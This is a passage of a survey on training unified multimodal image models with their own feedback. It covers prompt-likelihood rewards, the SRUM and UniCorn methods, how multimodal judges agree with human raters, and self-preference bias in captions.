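*PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) also found that likelihood was a better reward than requested scores. It used a separate judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, and compared the likelihood the judge assigned to the prompt with the scores it wrote when asked. With the likelihood reward, the picture generator Z-Image improved from 75 to 82 on GenEval. This was not self-feedback, because the judge was a separate model, but it suggests that the result is not specific to BAGEL.

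Both groups attribute the advantage to pretraining, when a model that reads images learns to predict the text that accompanies them. Prompt likelihood uses this ability, but the model may have had little training in rating pictures on a numerical scale. The explanation also fits the finding that the pretrained version of Gemma was better at judging images than the instruction-tuned one.

### Whether a model is its own best judge

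Huang and colleagues also kept prompt likelihood as the reward and changed the judge. The table shows BAGEL's scores after training with some of the judges they tried:

| Judge | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short prompts | TIIF-Bench, long prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 84.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
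| Qwen3-VL-30B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| BAGEL, reading features only | 87.8 | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| BAGEL, reading and drawing features | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

BAGEL was the best judge on GenEval, but on TIIF-Bench it was about level with the 30-billion-parameter model. The differences among the top few judges are small enough that some could be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why much larger outside judges brought no advantage. Larger models may use their extra capacity for reasoning and following instructions, and the ability to match a picture with a caption may stop improving at a moderate size. Liu and colleagues found that larger judges gave better rewards, but their main judge had 32 billion parameters, and the Qwen judges in the table also improved up to about that size.

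The other suggested reason is that BAGEL's way of understanding images fits its way of generating them. The two branches come from the same pretraining, and Huang and colleagues say the branches share a tokenizer and a vision encoder. But their appendix explains that BAGEL has separate encoders for understanding and generation. The understanding branch normally uses features from the understanding encoder and can also receive features from the generation encoder.

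BAGEL's lead on GenEval comes from using features from both encoders. The score was 89.5 when BAGEL judged with both sets of features and 87.8 when it judged with the reading encoder's features alone, the same as with Qwen3-VL-8B as judge. This result is consistent with a special fit between judge and generator, but another possible explanation is that the drawing encoder's features contain details of the picture that the reading encoder drops.

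Self-judging also did slightly better in a second unified model, OmniGen2, which reads images with a 3-billion-parameter branch from the Qwen family. The model's average over four benchmark scores rose from 79.7 before training to 84.9 with its own branch as the judge, and to 83.7 with Qwen3-VL-30B, which has ten times as many parameters. Its own branch gave better results on GenEval and on long TIIF-Bench prompts, and the larger judge gave better results on the other two.

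### Whether the judge changes during training

When a text model judges its own answers, each update also changes the judge. BAGEL can avoid this because it has separate branches for understanding and generation. *BAGEL-7B-MoT FlowGRPO training*, a guide to training software from a different project, verl-omni, describes an option that updates the whole generation branch and freezes the understanding branch.

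Huang and colleagues describe the judge in their general method as frozen, but do not expressly say whether BAGEL's understanding branch was frozen when BAGEL judged its own images. If it was, training could neither corrupt the branch's weights nor make it a better judge.

Freezing the understanding branch might not keep the model's judgments entirely fixed. In BAGEL's usual design, features from the drawing encoder pass through the generation branch, whose weights were being trained. The best-performing judge used these features, so part of its computation would have changed during training unless the researchers kept an unchanged copy of the whole model for judging.

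Janus-Pro-7B, another unified model, uses the same language-model weights to interpret and generate images. In *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained it with SUDER, which uses the model's own likelihoods as rewards for both tasks. The reward for an image is the average log-probability of its prompt, and the reward for a description is the average log-probability of the image it describes. Each update changes both the generator and the judge. Even so, Janus-Pro's GenEval score rose from 79 to 84.

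Hong and colleagues then tried two separate models, one for drawing and one for reading, and froze each while they trained the other. Each outperformed the single model at its own task. The researchers conclude that a better reader gives the generator better rewards, and vice versa. Specialisation may also have helped, because the two skills can interfere when they share one set of weights. When the researchers trained the single model only to describe images, its score for drawing the right colours fell from 64 to 53.

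Hong and colleagues also found that training on only the highest- and lowest-rewarded of eight outputs worked slightly better than GRPO, which uses all eight. They think the rewards are noisy and that using only the extremes filters out some of the noise. The preference in DreamLLM for pairs that were far apart in the ranking is consistent with this explanation.

SUDER used 5,600 prompts from a benchmark's training set, and its images and prompts did not have to match. The researchers did not need captions at this stage because the model had already learned to connect text with images, an ability they list as a requirement of the method. Without that ability, the probability of "two cats on a red sofa" would be almost the same for every picture, and the differences within a group would be mostly noise.

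### What a prompt leaves out

Prompt likelihood covers only what the prompt mentions. If one of the two cats has five legs, "two cats on a red sofa" is still a good description of the picture, so the reward will probably change little. The same is true of an ugly or blurred picture if the cats and sofa are recognisable. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not directly measure beauty or safety, and suggest adding specialised rewards for both. Yes-or-no questions about the prompt have a similar limit. In the tests by Su and colleagues, the probability of "yes" often identified the right prompt, but it matched people's choices between two pictures only 56.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

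A mistake in an image can also be harder to detect when the prompt is long. If the probability of one word falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the average log-probability drops by 0.27 for a six-word prompt but only 0.008 for a 200-word prompt. Small variations in the other 199 words could easily hide it. Huang and colleagues tried adjusting the scores of individual tokens before averaging them. The best version raised BAGEL's score for long TIIF-Bench prompts from 84.3 to 85.1 but lowered its GenEval score from 89.5 to 88.4, so they kept the simple average.

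Some of a prompt's requirements are only implied. A picture for the prompt "hot coffee" should perhaps show steam, but the prompt doesn't mention it, and the likelihood of the prompt may hardly depend on whether the picture shows steam. Results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require knowledge of the world, give some support to this concern. BAGEL scored 0.53 before training on its own verdicts and 0.52 after. When it wrote out its reasoning about the prompt before drawing, its score rose from 0.70 before training to 0.76 after. The training seems to have made BAGEL better at drawing what a text describes, which helps with implied details only if they are written out first.

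A closer match to the prompt can also be harmful. If someone requests a misleading picture of a real event, prompt likelihood gives the highest reward to whichever picture shows the false event most faithfully. Huang and colleagues warn that this kind of training could make misleading or unsafe images easier to produce, and that a model trained to agree with its own reading may move away from what people want. They recommend safety filters, bias checks and human evaluation before anyone releases such a model.

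## Using image understanding to grade image generation

A model can learn from grading its own images only if it can recognize mistakes that it still makes. Researchers have measured how often unified models recognize such mistakes, and several have built self-feedback loops that use the gap between a model's ability to judge images and its ability to generate them.

### Mistakes a model can see but not avoid

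Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement*, had six unified models draw pictures for prompts ranging from a photo of a cat to an ice block at sixty degrees Celsius, then had each model judge whether its own pictures matched the prompts. The models rejected more of their pictures as the prompts got harder. In the worst case, VILA-U rejected 58%.

A rejection is evidence of a gap only if it is correct, so Han, Chen and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to check the rejected pictures. For most models and tasks, its judgments matched more than half of the rejections, and in some cases all of them. Human checks gave nearly the same rates of agreement for easy prompts, but differed from Qwen's by about 20 percentage points on average for hard ones. The researchers conclude that the rejections come mainly from poor drawing rather than poor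 judging.

However, agreement with half of the rejections is easy to reach. If 60 of a model's 100 pictures are wrong, a judge that rejects pictures at random will be right in about 60% of its rejections. The check also leaves out the pictures the models accepted, so it does not show how many mistakes they missed.

Show-o may have accepted many pictures that did not match their prompts. It rejected fewer than 1% of its pictures in the texture and shape tests and 4.7% in the spatial test, where its benchmark score was only 39 out of 100. Han, Chen and colleagues read this as a small gap, but a judge that approves almost everything would produce the same figures. *Janus-Pro-R1* (2025) reports this kind of error in a version of Janus-Pro fine-tuned on examples, which accepted its own picture for the prompt "a square apple" even though the picture did not match. A model's bias toward ordinary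 apples may cause both the bad drawing and the bad judgment.

Wang and colleagues compared reading and drawing more directly, with 646 questions that a model can answer in words or with a picture. For example, it can name a novel's author or draw his portrait. On questions about world knowledge, BAGEL was right 88% of the time in words and 59% in pictures. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 had a similar gap, with 96% in words and 68% in pictures. BAGEL answered 52% of these questions correctly in both forms, which is about what one would expect if its ability to answer in words were unrelated to its ability to draw the answer (0.88 × 0.59 ≈ 0.52).

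Image understanding was not always ahead of image generation by a useful margin. Asked to swap the numbers of two kinds of object, such as three ducks and two birds, BAGEL was right 17% of the time in words and 8% in pictures. It followed instructions to change an image better in pictures than in words. *UniRL* (Mao, Yang and Shou, 2025) also found mixed results. Asked about pictures they had drawn correctly, Show-o answered 83% of the questions correctly and Janus-Pro only 69%. Show-o was right on just 10% of questions that required naming two objects and their relative position, so it would be of little use as a judge for teaching a model to put a cat to the left of a dog.

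*GIR-Bench* (2025) suggests three causes of the gap. The image generator learned to produce realistic pictures more than logically correct ones. In many unified models, only a narrow connection carries information from the language model to the generator. The training data also contains few examples of reasoning that leads step by step to a picture. The second cause applies less to BAGEL, because its two branches exchange information at every layer.

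A model can improve its image generation by grading its own pictures, even if it grades them imperfectly. Han, Chen and colleagues had Janus-Pro-7B generate ten pictures for each prompt and fine-tuned it on the one it rated most likely to match the prompt. Partway through, the model retried prompts for which it had accepted no picture. Its T2I-CompBench++ scores rose from 53.2 to 73.8 for colour and from 38.6 to 56.4 for texture. Training the same model with several outside reward models had produced scores of 70.5 and 50.9. Show-o's texture score also rose, from 66.8 to 74.1, although it had rejected almost none of its pictures. Lenient grading can still identify the better pictures because the method ranks them by the probability of a positive verdict.

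### SRUM: scoring each region

The loops described so far give each picture a single score. If the cats are right but the sofa is the wrong color, that score doesn't show which part to change. *SRUM* gives BAGEL separate scores for the parts of a picture.

BAGEL draws pictures for prompts from the training set of T2I-CompBench, reasoning in writing before it draws. SAM, an outside segmentation model, proposes regions because BAGEL needs help locating objects. BAGEL identifies the object in each region and scores it from −1 to 1 for relevance and quality. It also scores the layout of the whole picture from −1 to 1. The two scores are multiplied, so the researchers first rescale the layout score to between 0 and 1. Otherwise, a bad region in a badly composed picture would get a positive reward, the product of two negative scores.

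These scores can be rough. In the published example, for the prompt "a microwave hidden by a horse", BAGEL gave the layout 1.00 on the grounds that the horse hid the microwave from view. Yet it also identified one region as a microwave and gave that region 0.50. It gave 0.95 to each of six overlapping regions showing the horse.

The scores then set the weights in BAGEL's ordinary training loss. In that loss, the training program mixes a picture with random noise, and the model predicts the difference between the noise and the picture. The error is the squared distance between the prediction and the true difference. SRUM multiplies the error in each part of the picture by that part's score and the layout score, then adds the ordinary loss at reduced strength:

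$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha R \odot (v_\theta - (\epsilon - y_0))^2\big] + \lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert v_\theta - (\epsilon - y_0)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $y_0$ is the compressed picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $v_\theta$ is the model's prediction. $R$ is the map of regional scores, $\alpha$ is the layout score, and $\odot$ means that each part of the picture has its own weight. The second term keeps the model from drifting too far, and $\lambda_c = 0.5$ worked best.

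Each part of the picture therefore has a total weight of about $\alpha R + 0.5$. Suppose that BAGEL gives the layout of the brown-sofa picture 0.9, the cats 0.9 and the sofa −0.8. The weight is then 1.31 for the cats and −0.22 for the sofa, so training makes the model more likely to draw such cats and less likely to draw such a sofa. But a part with a mildly negative regional score, such as −0.4, still has a positive weight, so the model learns to reproduce the flaw, only more weakly. If the layout gets the lowest possible score, $\alpha$ is 0 and every part has a weight of 0.5, whatever its regional score.

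BAGEL scores all the pictures before training starts, with its understanding branch frozen, so the scoring neither improves nor gets worse during the run. Scoring 6,000 pictures took less than four hours on one H100 processor.

### What SRUM gained

The abstract of *SRUM* reports a rise from 82.18 to 88.37 on T2I-CompBench, but only the second score was obtained with written reasoning, which alone had raised BAGEL's score by 2.28 points before any training. The table compares scores either both with reasoning or both without it. The older metrics come from specialised image-recognition models, and the figures for them are averages over six categories.

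| Scoring and drawing mode | BAGEL | After SRUM | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scored by Qwen2.5-VL, without written reasoning | 82.18 | 86.55 | 4.37 |
| Scored by Qwen2.5-VL, with written reasoning | 84.46 | 88.37 | 3.91 |
| Older metrics, without written reasoning | 65.3 | 67.8 | 2.5 |
| Older metrics, with written reasoning | 70.4 | 72.5 | 2.2 |

The researchers attribute the smaller gains on the older metrics to those metrics' poor handling of complex prompts. Another possible explanation is that BAGEL learned to produce images that models like itself rate highly, since its own ratings and Qwen's both come from language models prompted to rate pictures. The gains on the older metrics still suggest that at least part of the improvement is real.

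The training prompts came from T2I-CompBench's training set, and the improvement also carried over only weakly to other tests. On GenEval, which tests similar skills, the average over six categories rose from 84.7 to 85.3. On T2I-ReasonBench, which requires outside knowledge, the score rose from 43.8 to 46.8, but fine-tuning BAGEL on its own pictures without scoring them had already brought it to 45.4.

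The regional scores account for a quarter or less of SRUM's gain on T2I-CompBench. Removing them lowered BAGEL's score by 1.04 points when it generated images directly and by 0.76 points when it reasoned first.

The final score was 88.37 with BAGEL's own verdicts and 88.01 when Qwen2.5-VL-32B replaced it as the judge. The 0.36-point difference is too small to show that BAGEL was the better judge, but BAGEL did at least as well as a model several times larger. Leaving out the layout score had a much larger effect, lowering the final score with the 32B judge to 85.53.

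To look for an explanation, the researchers compared both judges' scores with the final evaluator's on a set of saved pictures. The correlation was 0.58 for BAGEL and 0.43 for the outside judge. This is surprising, because the outside judges belonged to the same Qwen family as the evaluator. The correlations only measure agreement with another model, though, and people might have ranked the two judges differently.

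The method was less effective with BLIP3-o, the other model tested, whose score rose from 84.66 to 85.75. The researchers left out Show-o and Janus because weak image understanding or generation could bias the results. That is reasonable for testing the method, but it leaves open whether SRUM works when the model grades images poorly.

### UniCorn: one model in three roles

SRUM takes its prompts from a benchmark. In UniCorn (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), BAGEL proposes the prompts itself, then generates the images and judges them.

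People still divided the prompts into ten categories, such as counting, text in images and spatial layout, and wrote rules for each. BAGEL wrote an initial batch of prompts and picked the best as examples for the next batch. It produced 5,000 prompts this way and generated eight pictures for each. To judge a picture, it followed scoring criteria written for the category, explained its reasoning and gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers discarded any group of eight in which no picture scored at least 7.

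They then turn the remaining material into four kinds of training example:

| Kind | What the model sees | What it learns to produce | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | The prompt | The best picture | 5,000 |
| Caption | The best picture | The prompt | 5,000 |
| Judgement | The prompt and a picture | Its earlier reasoning and score | 3,000 |
| Reflection | The prompt, a worse picture and its verdict | The best picture | 1,000 |

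If a prompt asked for two cats and BAGEL drew one picture with two and another with three, it would learn to draw the first picture, describe it with the original prompt, repeat its criticism of the second picture, and correct that picture.

After 600 training steps, BAGEL had improved on all six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | BAGEL | After UniCorn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TIIF, short prompts | 71.0 | 74.7 |
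| TIIF, long prompts | 71.8 | 72.9 |
| WISE | 50 | 55 |
| OneIG-EN | 36.1 | 42.6 |
| T2I-CompBench | 82.2 | 88.5 |
| DPG-Bench | 84.0 | 86.8 |
| GenEval | 78 | 82 |

UniCorn scored higher on T2I-CompBench than SRUM did without written reasoning. Both started from the same score, and UniCorn did not use the benchmark's own prompts. UniCorn's gain on GenEval is less certain because it assumes a starting score of 78 for BAGEL. *Ask, Solve, Generate* lists BAGEL at 82, the same as UniCorn, and Huang and colleagues measured BAGEL at 84. It is also unclear whether UniCorn improved at counting. Its score for numbers on T2I-CompBench rose from 70.4 to 83.5, but on GenEval it counted no better than BAGEL. Han, Fang and colleagues themselves show failures with counting and with negation ("no cats"), and say that a model training on its own verdicts can hardly provide good supervision for such tasks.

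Training on prompt likelihood did not raise BAGEL's score on WISE, the test of world knowledge, when the model generated images without reasoning first. UniCorn may have done better because its criteria include factual and scientific accuracy, which goes beyond the words of the prompt, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

To test whether a stronger teacher would help, the researchers had Qwen3-VL-235B construct the training data instead. With this data, BAGEL scored 74.4 rather than 73.8 on TIIF (averaged over short and long prompts), 44.9 rather than 42.6 on OneIG-EN, and 54 rather than 55 on WISE. The larger model helped a little overall but required much more compute.

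BAGEL's own data had a clearer advantage on UniCycle, a test that Han, Fang and colleagues designed. The model draws a picture and then answers questions about it, and an outside model checks the answers against the prompt. A prompt counts as passed only if every answer is right. The original BAGEL passed 36.6% of prompts, the version trained on Qwen's data passed 40.0%, and UniCorn passed 46.5%.

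However, UniCycle measures consistency, not accuracy. If the prompt asks for two cats and the model draws three, it will pass if it miscounts them as two and fail if it counts them correctly. UniCorn's training also closely resembled the test, because one of its tasks was to recover the prompt from a picture the model had drawn.

The researchers ran only one round, so the results do not show whether BAGEL could have proposed harder prompts or judged more accurately after training. They also tried the method on Janus-Pro, whose WISE score rose from 35 to 42 and whose TIIF score rose from 63.2 to 65.9.

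### Starting from photographs or from known answers

A judge's task is easier if it has something to compare the picture with. *Ask, Solve, Generate* starts from 10,000 unlabelled images. The model describes an image, draws a new picture from the description, and answers the same questions about both. The main part of the reward is the average agreement between the two sets of answers:

$$S = \frac{m(b_1, a_1) + m(b_2, a_2) + \dots + m(b_M, a_M)}{M}$$

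Here $M$ is the number of questions, $a_1$ is the answer to the first question about the original image, $b_1$ is the answer to the same question about the new copy, and $m$ measures how well two answers match. If the original shows two cats and the copy shows three, the answers to "How many cats are there?" should differ. If the model miscounts, it may miss this difference or give a good copy a low score. A second part of the reward uses fixed similarity measures to compare the original description with a new description of the copy and with the copy itself.

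Unlike SRUM, this method also trains the judge. The researchers ask each question in seven wordings and reward the model for giving its most common answer. They also reward it for asking questions that it finds moderately difficult. All seven answers may agree even when the model is unsure, so part of the difficulty score comes from how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words.

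Three models each gained three points on GenEval: BLIP3-o rose from 84 to 87, BAGEL from 82 to 85, and VARGPT-v1.1 from 53 to 56. For BLIP3-o, the gain disappeared without the comparison of answers. Training the judge mattered less, since BLIP3-o still reached 86 when training improved only its image generation.

Mao and colleagues take the correct answers from the prompts. These follow templates based on GenEval's six categories, with 80 object names from a labelled photo collection and 80 from GPT-4o. If the prompt is "a photo of three vases", the model generates the image and is then asked how many items it shows. A keyword rule scores the answer, which must contain "three" and "vase". The model's reading of the image affects the reward, but people wrote the rule that defines a correct answer.

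With this method, an error in image understanding can hide an error in image generation. If Show-o is asked for three vases and draws four, training can make the answer "three" more likely by teaching the model to draw three vases or by teaching it to count four as three. Mao and colleagues trained understanding and generation together, and their counting results suggest that something like this may have happened. With supervised fine-tuning, Show-o's overall GenEval score rose from 60 to 77, but its counting score fell from 67 to 62. With reinforcement learning, the overall score rose to 71 and the counting score fell to 65.

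### What learning to draw does to reading

Training a model to draw can also change its ability to read images, and so its ability to judge. The effects range from none to near-total loss:

| Model and training | Reading test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAGEL, UniCorn's generation examples only | MME perception | 1685 | 311 |
| BAGEL, all four kinds of UniCorn example | MME perception | 1685 | 1660 |
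| BAGEL, SRUM | MME perception | 1687 | 1673 |
| BLIP3-o, separate weights for drawing | MMMU | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| Show-o, UniRL with fine-tuning | Naming a single object | 99% | 8% |
| Show-o, UniRL with reinforcement learning | Naming a single object | 99% | 92% |

The first row is the most alarming because the damage did not show in the drawing benchmarks. BAGEL's score on short TIIF prompts rose from 71.0 to 72.3, while its score on MMBench, which tests question answering about images, fell from 84.6 to 24.3. A developer who tested only image generation would have considered the training a success, but the model would have been nearly useless as a judge in the next round.

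This collapse probably happened because the prompt passes through BAGEL's understanding branch. Although BAGEL has separate branches, an update meant to improve drawing can therefore change the understanding branch unless the researchers freeze it. UniCorn's other examples prevented most of the damage by giving the model practice in producing text about images. Leaving out only the judgement examples lowered the MME perception score to 1542, and leaving out only the captions lowered it to 1653.

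*Ask, Solve, Generate* adds one small set of weights for drawing and another for reading, and keeps the original model fixed. When the researchers trained only the drawing weights, the reading scores could not change. When they instead trained all of BLIP3-o with the full method, its drawing score on GenEval fell from 84 to 83, and its reading score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, fell from 50.6 to 50.2.

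Show-o suddenly became unable to name single objects. Mao and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, since the test used different objects from those in training. Reinforcement learning did much less harm and raised overall reading accuracy from 71% to 79%.

Training a model on pictures it has selected can also improve its judgment of pictures. Han, Chen and colleagues compared Janus-Pro's judgments before and after it was trained on its own selections. Where the two versions disagreed, Qwen's judgment matched the new version's in 67% of cases involving textures and 65% involving shapes, but only 38% involving spatial relations. Most of the improvement came from rejecting pictures that the old version had wrongly accepted.

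They explain this with a calculation that derives the probability of a prompt $x$, given a picture $y$, from the model's drawing probabilities:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} p(y \mid x')}$$

The sum covers all the prompts being considered. If training makes a three-cat picture less likely for the prompt "two cats", the formula also makes "two cats" a less likely description of that picture, unless the picture becomes less likely for other prompts to the same degree. The effect should be strongest when the training examples resemble the picture, as they did for Janus-Pro. But the formula assumes that the model interprets pictures by reversing the process it uses to draw them. A model that can recognise pictures it cannot draw does not fully satisfy that assumption, and BAGEL's image understanding collapsed, which shows that the two abilities need not improve together.

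### Why numerical scores helped here

SRUM and UniCorn both improved BAGEL using numerical scores, but Huang and colleagues found that asking for a score from 1 to 5 made the same model worse. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, so most explanations are conjecture.

SRUM allows decimals between −1 and 1, and UniCorn uses whole numbers from 0 to 10, so there should be fewer ties than on a five-point scale. SRUM worked substantially worse when the researchers replaced its scores with 0 or 1, which is some direct evidence that finer scales matter. But the horse that got 0.95 six times suggests that BAGEL makes little use of the extra values.

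More specific instructions may also have helped. SRUM judges one region at a time and the layout separately, and UniCorn uses different criteria for each category. UniCorn's judge also reasons before giving a score. SRUM's instructions for judging the layout put the score before the reason, so the explanation cannot influence the score.

How the scores were used in training is probably at least as important. Huang and colleagues used them in reinforcement learning, where the model kept drawing new pictures and could drift towards whatever the judge overrated. In SRUM and UniCorn, BAGEL drew and scored its pictures once, before training. UniCorn then trained BAGEL to draw only the best picture in each group, so a wrong score often made no difference. If the judge gives eight pictures 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5 and 4, swapping the lower scores among themselves doesn't change which picture the model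 learns to draw, whereas in group-relative reinforcement learning every score affects the update.

Some of the improvement may not have come from the scores. Fine-tuning on unscored pictures produced about half of SRUM's gain on T2I-ReasonBench. UniCorn's caption examples train BAGEL to give the original prompt a high probability when given the picture, and Huang and colleagues successfully used that same probability as a reward. Keeping UniCorn's training examples but choosing the pictures at random would show how much its scores contribute, but Han, Fang and colleagues do not report such a test.

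## How well multimodal judges agree with people, and whether they favour their own work

In many of the image experiments, models supplied both the rewards and the final scores. Even when two models agree, as BAGEL did to some extent with SRUM's evaluator, people may disagree with both. A model may also score its own work higher than it deserves.

Suppose a model gives its own captions an average score of 0.80 and other models' captions 0.70. It may be favouring itself, or its captions may be better. If other judges also score its captions 0.10 higher than the rest, they probably are better. If the other judges score them all about the same, the model is probably overrating its own, unless it detects a real difference that the others miss. Human labels or a known correct answer can show whether it does.

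An impartial judge can still be inaccurate. A model could show no preference for its own captions and still pick the better of two captions only half the time. To measure accuracy, researchers need human verdicts on the same outputs and a measure of how often people agree with each other.

### Agreement with people

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of outputs for each of four tasks: drawing a picture from a prompt, editing a picture, writing text with pictures in it, and reasoning about pictures.

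For the first three tasks, nine models judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then compared the outputs in each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, without knowing which models had produced them. The researchers then dropped ties, near-ties and pairs on which the annotators strongly disagreed, which left about half. For the reasoning task, the better output had to give the right answer, with reasoning in which none of the three annotators found a major error.

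The table shows how often some of the judges chose the output that people preferred. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Judge | Pictures | Edited pictures | Text with pictures | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% |
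| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 59.4% | 61.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 50.4% | 57.1% | 48.4% | 47.5% |

The annotators agreed with each other 95.6% of the time on the first three tasks, but their lead over the models would be smaller on an unselected set of pictures. Dropping pairs on which people disagreed raised the human figure, and leaving out those on which the models agreed probably lowered the models' figures, since the models would have been right about most of them.

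Open models have improved since then. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, report 72.7% on the picture task for Qwen3.5-397B, close to Gemini 3 Pro's result. They also trained a judge with only 9 billion parameters, raising its score from 66.9% to 72.0%. It learned from 31,835 pairs of pictures with human preference labels, and from scoring rules and detailed scores that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), a benchmark for edited images, still reports a substantial gap between closed and open systems.

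Judges look more accurate when they answer specific questions. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), people and models answered yes-or-no questions about generated images, and three closed models agreed with people about 85% of the time. However, many of the answers would have matched by chance. Gemini 3 Pro's reported agreement is 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement.

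A judge's accuracy also depends on how researchers obtain its verdict. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B chose the better picture 59.4% of the time when it compared two, but only 26.5% when it scored them separately. Ties probably explain the gap, since two equal scores do not identify a winner. A second figure of 58.0% probably reflects a different treatment of ties. Hu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B performed at chance when asked to compare pictures, but reached 58.3% with VQAScore, which uses the model's probabilities instead of a written verdict. This fits the earlier results with DreamLLM and BAGEL, where probabilities made better rewards than counted answers or requested scores.

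### Choosing between two pictures from one model

In a self-feedback loop, the judge usually compares outputs from the same generator, which are harder to tell apart. On the picture task, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different models but only 70.4% of pairs from the same model. The figures were 75.6% and 66.8% for GPT-5, and 71.0% and 59.1% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

A judge with 59% accuracy would choose the wrong output in about four in ten preference pairs. Training loops usually do better because they can choose easier pairs. For example, the best and worst of ten or more pictures tend to differ more than two pictures that nine models could not agree on. Hu and colleagues also had judges choose the best of eight outputs. When GPT-5 chose, the picture generator FLUX's score on another benchmark rose from 73% to 79%. Across the tasks, judges that did well on Multimodal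 RewardBench 2 also tended to select better outputs.

Taking a majority vote over nine verdicts from the same judge on the same question raised the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models by about one percentage point and did not help the Qwen3-VL models. Most of their errors therefore recur when the question is repeated, so a self-feedback loop would not remove them by averaging several scores from one judge.

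Multimodal judges consistently err in favour of answers that contain pictures. On the reasoning task, when one answer had pictures and the other was text only, GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time if the better answer had pictures and 38.9% of the time if the better answer was text only. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3 Pro, at 17.9 percentage points. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to add pictures whether or not they help, much as text models learned to write longer answers.

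### What an overall rating can hide

A judge can agree with people about which picture is better but weigh the pictures' qualities differently. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of generated pictures. The raters gave an overall preference and judged beauty, visual flaws, anatomy, composition, style, and whether the requested objects were present.

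GPT-4o, the best general-purpose model, had a correlation of 0.46 with people's overall ratings, similar to the 0.50 of PickScore, a small model trained on human preferences. Parthasarathy and colleagues call this good alignment. The correlation is modest in absolute terms, but only one person rated each pair, so it is hard to know how much higher a perfect judge could have scored.

People's overall ratings were strongly related to their ratings of every quality except whether the requested objects were present, which was closely related to the overall rating for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's ratings of the separate qualities were only weakly related to each other, whereas people's ratings of composition, for instance, were strongly related to their ratings of object presence.

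The researchers then tested some qualities in isolation, with yes-or-no questions:

| Quality | Human evaluator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best model trained for the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anatomy | 78.2% | 51.6% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Relative position of two objects | 99% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 91.2% |
| Style | 79% | 61.8% | 60.4% | 81.8% |

The anatomy test used images rendered from a 3D human body, half of them with impossible joint positions. The models did little better than guessing. The main failure the researchers describe is that GPT-4o and others called natural but dynamic poses, such as kicking a football, impossible. Training a generator on such a judge's feedback might teach it to draw people standing stiffly without teaching it to avoid impossible limbs.

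These models date from 2024, and newer ones may judge anatomy better. But the judge in *ImagenWorld* (2026) was too lenient about visual flaws such as unreadable text, even though on most criteria its rankings of pictures agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other.

A judge can agree with people most of the time while ignoring a quality they care about, because good qualities often occur together. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs of pictures, only one picture has the right objects. In 80 pairs, that picture also has the better anatomy, and people prefer it. In the other 20, its anatomy is so bad that people prefer the other picture. A judge that chooses by objects alone will agree with people 80% of the time. Once the generator has learned to draw the right objects, though, the pictures differ mostly in anatomy, and the same judge can only guess which one people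 will prefer.

### Self-preference in captions

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference using captions of photographs. Twelve multimodal models each captioned 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, which produced 1,296,000 scores.

The researchers first calculate the average score $\Phi_{ij}$ that judge $j$ gives to the captions of generator $i$. Some judges are more generous than others, so they subtract each judge's mean $m_j$ and divide by its standard deviation $d_j$:

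$$z_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - m_j}{d_j}$$

Some generators also write better captions. The researchers therefore compare the model's verdict on its own captions with all twelve judges' verdicts on those same captions:

$$\text{self-preference}_i = \frac{z_{ii} - \text{mean}(z_{i1},\dots,z_{i12})}{\text{std}(z_{i1},\dots,z_{i12})}$$

If a model gives its own captions a score of 1.5, and the twelve judges' scores for those captions have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the model's self-preference is 2.0.

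All twelve models had positive values, with and without the reference captions. The test without captions is closer to a self-feedback loop, and in it InternVL2.5-8B had the highest value (3.03), followed by DeepSeek-VL2 (2.00), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.84) and LLaVA-OneVision-7B (1.83). The other eight were between 0.86 and 1.26, including GPT-4o at 1.08.

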